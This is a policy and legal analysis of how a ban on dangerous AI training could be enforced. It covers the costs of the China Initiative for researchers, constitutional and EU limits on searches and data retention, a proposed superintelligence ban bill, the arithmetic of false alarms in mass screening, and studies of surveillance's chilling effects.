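The Justice Department's China Initiative caught some serious offenders. A jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aircraft-engine technology. Another jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to investigators about his part in a Chinese recruitment program. But cases against other academics failed. FBI agents followed Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and his son for nearly two years and found no evidence of spying. Prosecutors instead charged Hu with hiding a post at a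 Chinese university, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an MIT professor arrested a year earlier. The department ended the initiative the next month.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ran a parallel inquiry by writing to universities about scientists' foreign ties. *Science* magazine reported in 2023 that the agency had raised concerns about 246 scientists, 81 percent of whom identified as Asian, and that 103 had lost their jobs. Most of them never faced a criminal charge.

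The effects spread well beyond the people under investigation. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues report a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent now avoided applying for them. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, ran the survey, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer.

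Publication records don't have that problem. The same research team used the addresses on scientists' papers to count 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and left between 2010 and 2021. Departures rose by 75 percent after the initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic, hostility toward Asian Americans and better jobs in China probably account for part of the increase.

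Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues made a closer comparison in *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024), using the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists. After the NIH inquiries began in 2018, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those with collaborators in other foreign countries, especially when the measure included how often others cited their work. The decline was largest in fields that had relied heavily on NIH money and Chinese partners. The pandemic is less likely to explain this result because both groups lived through it, although travel to China was restricted for longer than travel to most places.

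An AI treaty should avoid some of this damage, because it would select people by what they know rather than by ancestry and would have China's cooperation. But the scientists in the survey were afraid partly because they couldn't tell which ordinary contacts might later look criminal, and researchers would face similar uncertainty if an international body could change which research was forbidden. Article IX would also let Chinese officials interview scientists who had emigrated from China and still had relatives there. An American official in the room might prevent open threats but could do little about the scientists' fears for those relatives.

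### Would penalties be enough?

Close monitoring may be unnecessary if most researchers would stop without it. Scher and colleagues think most of them want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", and suggest that governments start by restricting the funding and publication of dangerous work. Few people would spend years on research that they couldn't publish, sell or mention to an employer. If developing better methods also requires large experiments, cutting off investment would stop much of the progress without home visits to researchers.

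At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments in genetic engineering, and national funding agencies soon adopted similar rules. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, despite a broad scientific consensus against it. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans and had not raised a public alarm. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

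How much one such person matters depends on the offense. Suppose that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the number of people working on it, and that penalties and lost funding deter nine in ten researchers. A yearly improvement factor of 3 would then fall to about 1.12. In the earlier illustrative timetable, if chips themselves didn't improve, sixteen chips would become enough for a dangerous training run after about 48 years instead of five. Imperfect deterrence could therefore achieve most of the purpose of a research ban, although the same success rate would be far too low to prevent the final, catastrophic run.

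The weak point is the assumption that progress is proportional to effort. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, which accounts for a large part of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. If the next discovery of that size needs only a few people and ordinary computers, deterring 90 percent of researchers might only delay it. Scher and colleagues concede that a small group exploring a different approach to AI would be hard to detect. Deterrence is therefore a good first measure, and the risk justifies interviewing the few thousand people most likely to make such a discovery, but not everyone who has taken a course in machine learning.

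### When AI does the research

All of this assumes that people do the research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work.

If AI systems save human labor in proportion to the share of work they lead, a project that once needed 5,000 people would need 3,700 when AI leads 26 percent of the work, 500 when it leads 90 percent and 50 when it leads 99 percent. Smaller teams are harder to find and have fewer potential informers. Again assuming that each insider has a 1 percent chance of reporting an illegal project, a team of 287 would shrink to 29 if AI led 90 percent of the work, and the chance that anyone reports the project would fall from 94 percent to 25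 percent. At 99 percent, the team would shrink to three people and the chance would fall to 3 percent.

Automation could also enable more people to do forbidden research. A list of 5,000 experts is useful only while the research requires expertise. If someone with basic skills could ask an AI system to search for better training methods, the authorities would have to consider the millions of people in the last row of the table.

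In that case, watching the AI systems might work better than watching their users. The strongest models mostly run in large data centers, which inspectors would already be visiting under the draft agreement. The companies that run them could block requests for forbidden research and report persistent offenders, as many already look for users trying to make biological weapons. Users' conversations would go through automated checks, but nobody would need to interview the users or restrict their travel.

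Such checks would miss anyone running a downloaded model on a private computer. Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, which made it safer to let people keep using them. Anthropic's estimate makes it harder to assume that the models of late 2026 are so limited. A ban that began before comparable models became free to download could keep most automated research inside monitored data centers. Under a later ban, interviewers could learn where a researcher worked and whom he met, but they would have to inspect his computer to find out what automated research it was running.

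## What courts and statutes allow

In the United States, the main constitutional limit on police searches of a researcher's computer, or of a house that might contain chips, is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. To search a home, police normally need a warrant. A judge can issue one only if they show probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime in a particular place. Signing a moratorium would not loosen this rule, because the Supreme Court held in Reid v. Covert (1957) that an international agreement can't override the Constitution.

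Police can do some kinds of surveillance without a warrant because courts don't count them as searches. So what judges count as a search largely determines whether enforcers could look for hidden chips without suspecting anyone in particular.

### Heat cameras and electricity meters

In 1992, federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis in his Oregon home. They pointed a heat camera at it for a few minutes from a car across the street and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. A judge issued a warrant based on the heat readings, informants' tips and Kyllo's electricity bills, and the agents found more than 100 plants. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that using the camera was a search and so required a warrant. The government argued that the camera had recorded only heat leaving the walls. Justice Antonin Scalia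 replied that in a home "all details are intimate details", since a warm patch might show when someone takes a bath.

Under this ruling, American police would need a warrant to point a heat camera at a house, so they could not copy Malaysia's electricity company, which flies drones along streets to look for warm houses. But the ruling covers only devices "not in general public use", and anyone can now buy a heat camera that plugs into a phone for a few hundred dollars. Businesses also have less protection than homes. In Dow Chemical v. United States (1986), the Court let regulators photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant, so aerial searches for large data centers would probably be lawful.

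Naperville, Illinois, runs its own electricity utility. It installed meters that recorded each home's use every 15 minutes, and kept the data for up to three years. When residents sued, a federal appeals court held in Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville (2018) that collecting the data was a search, because such frequent readings can show when people are at home and what appliances they use. But the court allowed the program because the city wanted the data to run the grid, had no plans to prosecute anyone, and had promised not to give the data to police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that their conclusion might change if readings became more frequent or police could get them more easily.

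A program that used the meters to find illegal AI chips would lack most of the features that made Naperville's reasonable. However, the ruling binds federal courts in only three states, and it concerned a public utility. A private company reading its customers' meters for billing is not a government search. In United States v. McIntyre (2011), another appeals court held that a customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in an electricity company's ordinary usage records. In Sacramento, the judge stopped the zip-code lists under a state privacy law but rejected the constitutional claim.

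Monthly electricity totals, which have the least legal protection, would be enough to pick out a house with sixteen H100s. Police would need hourly readings, which have more protection, to tell the chips from a heated swimming pool. If a court let police see only monthly totals, they couldn't use the kind of filter that shortened Sacramento's lists, and could end up visiting many more innocent people's homes.

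### Sales and payment records

The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the records their bank keeps or the telephone numbers they dial, because they voluntarily gave this information to a company. Under this "third-party doctrine", investigators can usually get such records without a warrant.

Carpenter v. United States (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. While investigating a series of store robberies, the FBI obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to, a total of 12,898 location points. Investigators had a court order, but the law it was issued under required less than probable cause. The Court ruled five to four that obtaining the records was a search and generally needed a warrant. It reasoned that people can hardly avoid carrying a phone and that the phone's records reveal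 almost everywhere they go. The Court called its decision narrow and left the rulings on bank records and dialed numbers in place.

Investigators could probably still get a receipt for two servers without a warrant, because it is much more like a bank record than like four months of a person's movements. Congress could also require sellers to report every AI chip they sell. Banks already have to report cash transactions above $10,000, a requirement the Supreme Court upheld in 1974. A continuous log of what someone's home computer was doing would be closer to the phone location records in Carpenter.

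Authorities would need a law that clearly allowed them to collect everyone's records. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' calls under a law that covered records "relevant" to an authorized investigation. In ACLU v. Clapper (2015), an appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorized such broad collection. The judges didn't decide whether the Constitution would allow Congress to authorize it.

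### Rented chips

Someone who can't hide a cluster might rent one. In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) examines what the US government could demand from companies that rent out computing power. Her answer depends on whether the government wants usage figures, the customer's data, or a way to break the customer's encryption.

Lu thinks the third-party doctrine probably leaves usage figures, such as how much computing power a customer used and for how long, with little protection. She also thinks the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak, allows it to require companies to report such objective facts. She is more doubtful about making companies give opinions. A draft Commerce Department rule from 2024 would have required companies to report foreign customers who were training large models with capabilities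 useful for cyberattacks. It didn't explain how a company would recognize those capabilities, and Lu points out that checking for them could mean looking at the customer's data.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer encryption that can keep a customer's data unreadable even to them, including while the chips are processing it. Courts have not settled whether a customer who encrypts data this way can reasonably expect privacy. Lu compares it to locking a briefcase, which courts have accepted as a sign that the owner reasonably expects privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues instead that encryption only makes data hard to understand, and that police who have lawfully obtained a coded message may decode it, just as they may piece together a shredded letter.

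The Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to a company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons. American law requires online companies to report images of child sexual abuse that they find, but not to look for them. Several appeals courts have held that companies that choose to look aren't acting for the government. Lu argues that a law ordering cloud companies to inspect what their customers were training could turn the companies into government agents, who would have to follow the Fourth Amendment. Appeals courts disagree about whether police may open a file that a program has flagged but no employee has seen. That would matter for a moratorium because programs would have to do most of the checking.

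Lu's most ambitious claim is that forcing a company to write software to defeat its own encryption would be compelled speech. Apple made that argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted its help unlocking a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before a court ruled on it. The claim seems weaker than her argument about searches, because software that unlocks a phone is functional and expresses very little.

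If Lu is right, a limit measured in FLOP is much easier to enforce lawfully than a limit based on what a model can do. An official can estimate FLOP from the number of chips and the hours they ran. But the draft agreement would also restrict mid-sized runs to approved training techniques, and an inspector would have to read the code to check those. The constitutional difficulty concerns customers who never applied for permission, because developers who did apply would hand over their code themselves.

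### A meter that reports only violations

If a meter in a home computer reported only forbidden training, courts might not treat it as a search under the Fourth Amendment. In United States v. Jacobsen (1984), the Supreme Court held that a chemical test showing only whether a powder is cocaine is not a search, because nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing cocaine. In Illinois v. Caballes (2005), it applied the same reasoning to a drug-sniffing dog at a traffic stop.

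A meter that simply counted arithmetic would lose this defense once the limit fell low enough to catch people playing games, because the Court distinguished the dog from Kyllo's heat camera on the ground that the camera could also detect lawful activity. By forcing the limit down, better algorithms would make the meter more necessary but harder to defend in court. The Court has also been stricter about homes, ruling in Florida v. Jardines (2013) that bringing a drug-sniffing dog to someone's front door was a search.

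### Publishing a better method

Governments can forbid a training run because it is an act, but a research ban would also restrict what people write. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method and wrote a program for it. The State Department classed the program as a munition and told him he needed an arms-export license to publish it. In Bernstein v. United States (1999), an appeals panel ruled two to one that the program's source code was a form of expression. It held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking) because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no quick way to get a judge to review a refusal.

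The appeals court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so Bernstein is not a binding precedent. Other appeals courts have since agreed that code can be protected speech, but in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), one still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government could use that reasoning to ban a ready-made program for training forbidden models, but it would have more trouble banning a paper that explained the idea behind the program. A court that followed the Bernstein panel might also find that the draft agreement gives its international body too much discretion to change the list of forbidden research.

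The government once persuaded a judge to stop publication of a dangerous idea. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used unclassified sources and interviews, but under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article, writing that wrongly ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Six months later, while an appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case and the magazine published the article, so no higher court decided whether the order was constitutional.

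Supporters of a research ban could cite Warren's ruling if they could show that a method was about as dangerous as a hydrogen bomb design. That would be hard to show for a technique that cut training costs by 20 percent, even though many such techniques together could make home training dangerous. The government would have a stronger legal case if it began by refusing to fund the research. Officials could also ask to interview researchers, but the Fifth Amendment would let researchers refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, unless the government promised not to use those answers against them.

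### European limits on keeping everyone's data

The European Union's Court of Justice has ruled against laws that make companies keep data about the whole population. A 2006 directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), the Court struck down the directive because it covered people with no connection to any crime. In Tele2 Sverige (2016), it ruled that national governments could not require companies to keep everyone's records for fighting crime, although they could order them to keep data about particular people or places connected with serious crime.

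The Court allowed an exception in La Quadrature du Net (2020). A government may order companies to keep everyone's data when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, and a court or independent authority must be able to review it. In 2022, the Court refused to extend this exception to ordinary crime, however serious, in a case about a man convicted of murder in Ireland partly on the basis of phone records.

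A government enforcing a moratorium would therefore have to argue that secret training threatens national security and show concrete signs of the threat. If it succeeded, the time limit might not restrain it much. France's highest administrative court accepted in 2021 that the country faced a threat to national security, and the French government has renewed its general order each year.

These rulings would apply most directly to searching network traffic for signs of distributed training. The closest precedent for screening electricity or sales records is probably a 2022 ruling on EU countries' automated checks of airline passengers' details against databases and risk criteria. The Court upheld the checks but restricted them to terrorism and serious crime, required a person to review every match, and barred self-learning AI from setting the criteria.

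The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that covers more countries, ruled on encryption in Podchasov v. Russia (2024). Russia had ordered the messaging service Telegram to help its security service decode users' messages. The court held that an order that would weaken encryption for every user was disproportionate. It reached much the same result as Lu on compelled decryption, but relied on the right to privacy instead of free speech.

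### Inspectors in data centers

Inspecting known companies raises fewer difficulties. In New York v. Burger (1987), the US Supreme Court allowed officials to inspect "closely regulated" businesses, in that case a vehicle junkyard, without a warrant, provided the law authorizing the inspections limited their time, place and scope. But in City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Court said it had recognized only four such industries, and it refused to add hotels. AI development might qualify if Congress required a license for it. If it didn't qualify, inspectors who were refused entry could still ask a judge for an administrative warrant, which doesn't require suspicion of a crime.

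The European Union already has some of the law that such a ban would need. Under its AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. The act doesn't ban training these models.

A 2025 bill in the United States Congress would require advanced AI developers to give the Energy Department their code, training data and model weights on request, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations, according to CongressDocket's summary. A March 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would stop the construction of large AI data centers until Congress passed safety laws. According to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the Sanders bill would also give the Energy Department inspection and subpoena powers,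 require quarterly reports on each AI data center, and restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban any system that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

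The 10²⁵ threshold is ten times the draft agreement's ceiling. Sixteen H100s would take about twenty years to reach it, so the pause would mainly affect large companies. But Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department could change the threshold as technology advanced. Wilkins also reports that AI laboratories would have to give the department's head complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers. To satisfy the test in Burger, the department would probably need rules on when inspectors could come and what they could examine.

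Under Senator Sanders' proposed ban on artificial superintelligence, the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison, and employees could be barred from the industry for 10 years. The Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, which the sponsors issued before they introduced the final text, compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Under the summary, companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. A new agency would monitor the most advanced systems throughout development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

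The magazine Reason objects that the bill would punish people for what AI might do later. The bill would ban superintelligence and any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six listed traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Sanders and Casar said when they announced the bill that current models could already automate research, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems in use today. It adds that the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

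The sponsors' case for the bill answers part of this criticism. They cite the abilities of current models as a reason to act, so they may well intend to outlaw some of those models. Sanders compares AI development to driving toward a cliff, where "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal". For people who share his estimate of the danger, it makes sense to ban a system before it does harm.

The wording is still unclear despite that argument. The Supreme Court has struck down criminal laws that were too vague for people to know what they forbade, as in Johnson v. United States (2015). A developer can calculate whether a training run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, but experts disagree about which abilities could lead to superintelligence. Casar has since called for a narrower bill against AI systems that build better AI. That bill would still have to define those systems, because almost every AI company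 now uses AI to write code.

The broader bill would also make it illegal to possess a system with one of these traits. If that covered downloaded models, someone could commit the crime at home without training a model. Police could get a warrant if they had evidence against a particular person, but the department's access to laboratories would not help them find that person.

The bill faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced it, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Democrats won the November midterm elections, and some of them want to prioritize a pause in the new Congress. President Trump, who opposes stricter oversight of AI, could veto such legislation.

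### What ordinary legislation could not do

The table gives the likely legal position of each measure. Several entries are predictions, because no court has ruled on a search for AI chips.

| Measure | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial and satellite searches for large data centers | Current law | Mostly current law |
| Inspections of licensed AI companies | New statute | Partly current law; a ban would need new legislation |
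| A register of chip sales | New statute | New legislation |
| Searching one suspect's home | Current law with a warrant, once the training is a crime | Similar |
| Screening everyone's electricity records | New statutes in some states; hourly data might still fail in court | New legislation with strict limits |
| Keeping everyone's network records | New statute, uncertain in court | Only for a serious threat to national security |
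| Banning publication of training methods | New statute, uncertain in court | New legislation, subject to freedom of expression |
| Continuous inspection of what every home computer is doing | Constitutional change | Constitutional or treaty change, or emergency powers |

Whether courts would allow routine visits to homes is harder to judge than the last row suggests. In Camara v. Municipal Court (1967), the Supreme Court let judges issue warrants for housing inspections across a whole area, based on the age and condition of its buildings, without evidence against any particular household. A government might ask for similar warrants to look for unregistered chips. But the Court saw those inspections as a way to get unsafe buildings repaired, and in City of Indianapolis v. Edmond (2000) it rejected police roadblocks that stopped drivers without suspicion to look for drugs. Chip inspections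 that could lead to a 20-year prison sentence would look much more like the roadblocks.

An emergency might justify broader searches for a while. The Supreme Court said in Edmond that police could almost certainly set up a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack, which suggests that they could also search more widely for a particular dangerous training run they knew was under way. The same searches would be much harder to justify every day for thirty years. A permanent exception would take a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and the European Court of Human Rights has never required such an emergency to be temporary.

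Many other countries have no comparable limits. Chinese police issue their own search warrants without a judge's approval, and Chinese courts can't strike down a law for violating the constitution. A 2017 Chinese law requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work. Russia requires telecommunications companies to store the content of messages for up to six months. It left the European Convention on Human Rights before the Podchasov ruling and would be free to ignore that ruling.

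These differences would complicate an agreement between the United States and China. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required officials to get a warrant if an owner refused to let the treaty's inspectors in. Under a similar rule for AI, an American judge could turn away Chinese inspectors who lacked evidence about a particular building. China's government could let American inspectors into any building, but if it kept them out of a secret laboratory, they would have no independent court to appeal to.

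## Studies of what mass surveillance costs ordinary people

A government with the legal power to screen every home computer would spend nearly all its effort on innocent people. Illegal training would be so rare that most alarms would be false, as with searches of electricity records.

### False alarms

Suppose that a government screens 100 million computers, and that 100 of them are training forbidden models. The test flags 99 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest:

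- illegal computers flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- innocent computers flagged: 99,999,900 × 0.001 = about 100,000
- share of flags that are correct: 99 / 100,099 = about 1 in 1,000

More generally, if a share b of all computers is illegal, and the test flags a share s of the illegal ones and a share f of the legal ones:

share of flags that are correct = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

When b is this small, catching more of the guilty hardly changes the share of flags that are correct. Even a perfect s would add only one correct flag. For half the flags to be correct, f would have to fall to about one in a million.

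A second check can achieve that, provided its errors are independent of the first check's. The table assumes each check has the same error rates.

| Checks a computer must fail | Illegal computers caught | Innocent owners still under suspicion | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Two, with related mistakes | 98 | 5,090 | 2% |
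| Three, with independent mistakes | 97 | Almost none | 99.9% |

It is hard to design two checks whose mistakes are independent. A film animator, or a student legally training small models, might fail the first check because the work resembles forbidden training, and would probably fail a similar second check for the same reason. The third row shows the result if 10,000 of the 100,000 innocent owners do such work and half of them fail again.

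To avoid this, the second check has to use a different kind of evidence, which usually means an official reads the owner's files or asks what the computer was doing. So 100,000 innocent people would have to open their computers to the government to clear themselves. If each case took an official one day, the checks would occupy 500 officials for a year.

A case from another kind of screening shows what can happen to someone wrongly flagged. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company, which has staff review such images, closed his account and reported him. The police obtained a warrant for his searches, messages, photographs and location history. They concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account.

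A decades-long ban would also require repeated screening. With monthly tests and a random error rate of 0.1 percent, about 30 percent of innocent owners would face at least one false alarm in thirty years. If the errors were not random, fewer people would come under suspicion, but the same animators and students would have to explain themselves repeatedly. The 0.1 percent rate is optimistic for a meter whose limit has fallen low enough to catch heavy gamers.

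### Reading and searching after Snowden

People may change what they do because someone could be watching, even if no test flags them. Lawyers call this a chilling effect when it discourages lawful behavior. It is hard to measure because researchers have to count things people didn't do.

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records and, through a program called PRISM, data from large internet companies. This let researchers compare people's behavior before and after the news.

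In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on topics that the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as dirty bombs. He fitted one trend line to the months before the leak and another to the months after. With the article on Hamas excluded, whose readership soared during two conflicts in Gaza, monthly views immediately fell by just under 25 percent. They had been growing by about 41,000 each month, then shrank by about 26,000 each month.

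English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15 percent of its views in the same month, so only about ten percentage points of the drop were specific to the terrorism articles. Penney also compared the most sensitive of these articles with articles nobody would worry about reading. Views of articles about infrastructure, such as bridges, hardly changed. Views of articles about security agencies fell by 19 percent in one version of the analysis and 7 percent in another, while views of the terrorism articles fell by about 25 percent in both. The estimated size of the chilling effect therefore depends a good deal on the statistical method.

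The long decline is less convincing than the sudden drop. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) notes that Penney's article counts covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones, while his totals for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms and kept growing. An informal reanalysis that extended the article counts to 2019 found that growth had returned to about its old rate. It found no clear drop in five other languages, or in Google searches for the same topics. The reanalysis joined two sets of counts, one with many missing days, so it doesn't refute Penney, but it gives reason to doubt that the effect was permanent.

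A different study of Google searches, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015), did find a drop. It followed 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its trading partners. Almost 6,000 paid raters each judged how likely one term was to get someone into trouble. Searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by about 10 percent after the leak. The same test on 2012 data showed no drop, so a seasonal pattern is unlikely to be the cause.

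Tucker had expected to find no effect, while her coauthor, who ran a privacy advocacy group, expected one. Their estimate of the American drop was sensitive to changes in the analysis, and Tucker put it at about 5 percent in a summary published by Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. Google's index gives only the relative popularity of searches, so it can't show how many people stopped searching.

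Marthews and Tucker note that they measured a reaction to publicity about surveillance, since the surveillance itself had been going on for years. A secret program has no chilling effect until someone reveals it. But a government enforcing a training ban could not avoid the effect through secrecy, because it would want people to know about the monitoring to deter violations, and a democracy would have to debate the law.

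The public also lost interest quickly. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* tracked Americans' web use for 30 weeks after the leak, mainly through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The share of users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week. By comparison, the birth of Prince George that July raised searches about the baby by 1.5 points in a day. Use of the anonymity network Tor rose by up to 10 percent, but only for three weeks. These figures measure interest in privacy, so they could miss people who avoided reading about bombs but never looked up encryption.

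### Experiments and surveys

Experiments can separate the effect of surveillance from everything else in the news. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 827 Swiss internet users answered questions 19 times over six weeks. Each time, participants were randomly assigned to read a notification and a news article that mentioned the collection of personal data, or versions that didn't.

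After reading articles about data collection, participants felt less comfortable giving opinions online, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of being comfortable fell by 13 percent for searching for sensitive information and by 23 percent for disclosing something personal. But people who happened to see more of these articles over the six weeks were not consistently less comfortable overall, so the experiment gives little evidence that the effect builds up. It also measured mostly what people said they felt, and much of the material concerned companies, which lack a government's power to arrest people.

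Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, tested fear of the state more directly, with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Reminding people that the government could see online activity lowered the response rate to politically sensitive questions by about three percentage points. The drop was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among the rest. These figures probably understate the total effect of surveillance, because people in the comparison group already knew the government could monitor them.

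Karpa also assured a third group that encryption kept their answers confidential, but the assurance made no detectable difference. This suggests that a privacy-preserving meter might not reassure people. Engineers might build a meter that reports only violations, but its owner would have to trust their claim that it does.

Surveys suggest that most people do not change their behavior in response to surveillance, while a minority changes it considerably. *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (Rainie and Madden, 2015) reports that 87 percent of Americans had heard of the government's surveillance programs, and that a quarter of those had changed how they used technology. In a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans cited in Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, 71 percent believed that the government was monitoring them online, but 89 percent reported no change in their behavior. Writers may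 be more cautious, since 28 percent of respondents to a 2013 survey by the writers' association PEN said they had censored themselves.

The harm can be much larger than these averages for people who feel singled out, as many scientists of Chinese descent did during the China Initiative. Under a training ban, those people would be programmers, students and hobbyists who wanted to do legal work close to what the ban prohibits. A fall of a few percent in Wikipedia reading is little help in estimating how many of them would give up machine learning altogether.

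### What bulk collection has found

Some of these harms would be easier to accept if mass surveillance reliably caught its intended targets. The best-documented test is the NSA's collection of Americans' telephone records. Analysts started from a suspect's number and could follow its contacts through three links. If every number had 75 contacts who were new to the search, one query would reach 75 × 75 × 75, or more than 420,000 numbers.

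The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified material, reported in January 2014 that it had "not identified a single instance" in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States (quoted in Perez 2014). In seven years the program had helped identify one terrorism suspect, whom the Board thought investigators would have found anyway.

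In 2015 Congress replaced the program with a narrower one, in which telephone companies kept the records until the NSA asked for them. That version cost about $100 million over four years. The Board later found that only two reports from the narrower program gave the FBI information it didn't already have, and that one of them led to a new investigation.

The Board reached a different conclusion in July 2014 about Section 702, a law that lets the NSA collect the emails and calls of specific foreigners abroad. The NSA had about 89,000 targets in 2013. The Board judged the program valuable and counted about 30 cases in which the program had first revealed an unknown suspect or plot. Section 702 also collects Americans' communications with the targets, but analysts begin with someone they have a reason to watch and can read what that person writes.

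David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, concluded in 2016 that the case for British agencies' bulk collection of communications records was proven. He relied largely on examples that the agencies had supplied, though he and his team had clearance to question them. The American and British agencies used the records differently, so his conclusion doesn't necessarily conflict with the American verdict.

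Screening every home computer for illegal training would share the main weakness of the American telephone program, which started with everybody to look for a handful of people. Following up a suspicious chip purchase would be more like Section 702, which starts with particular targets. Still, a poor record over seven years is weaker evidence against a system meant to stop something extremely rare, because the system may work well and have had nothing to catch in that time.

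### New uses for old tools

The benefits of a surveillance system may also be hard to predict because governments find other uses for it, as Sacramento's police did with electricity meters. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Singapore introduced the contact-tracing app TraceTogether and promised to use the data only to trace infections. Nearly 80 percent of residents had joined by January 2021, when a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. After complaints, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

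Technical systems built for a narrow purpose can spread to other uses in the same way. BT, a British internet provider, developed a filter called Cleanfeed to block images of child abuse. In 2011 a judge ordered BT to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a website that helped people find pirated films. The block was easier to order because BT already had the means to carry it out.

Governments have often used powers justified by terrorism mainly for ordinary policing. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the September 11 attacks, authorized police to search property and tell the owner only afterwards. In fiscal year 2013, investigators made 11,129 requests to conduct such searches or to delay notice further, and only 51 concerned terrorism. The other uses were lawful because the act had never restricted the power to terrorism, though most of the public debate had been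 about terrorism.

Section 702 has a better record, but it has this problem too. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that FBI staff had searched Section 702 data for 133 people arrested around the time of the George Floyd protests and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI had tightened its rules by the time the opinion was released, after breaking the earlier ones for years.

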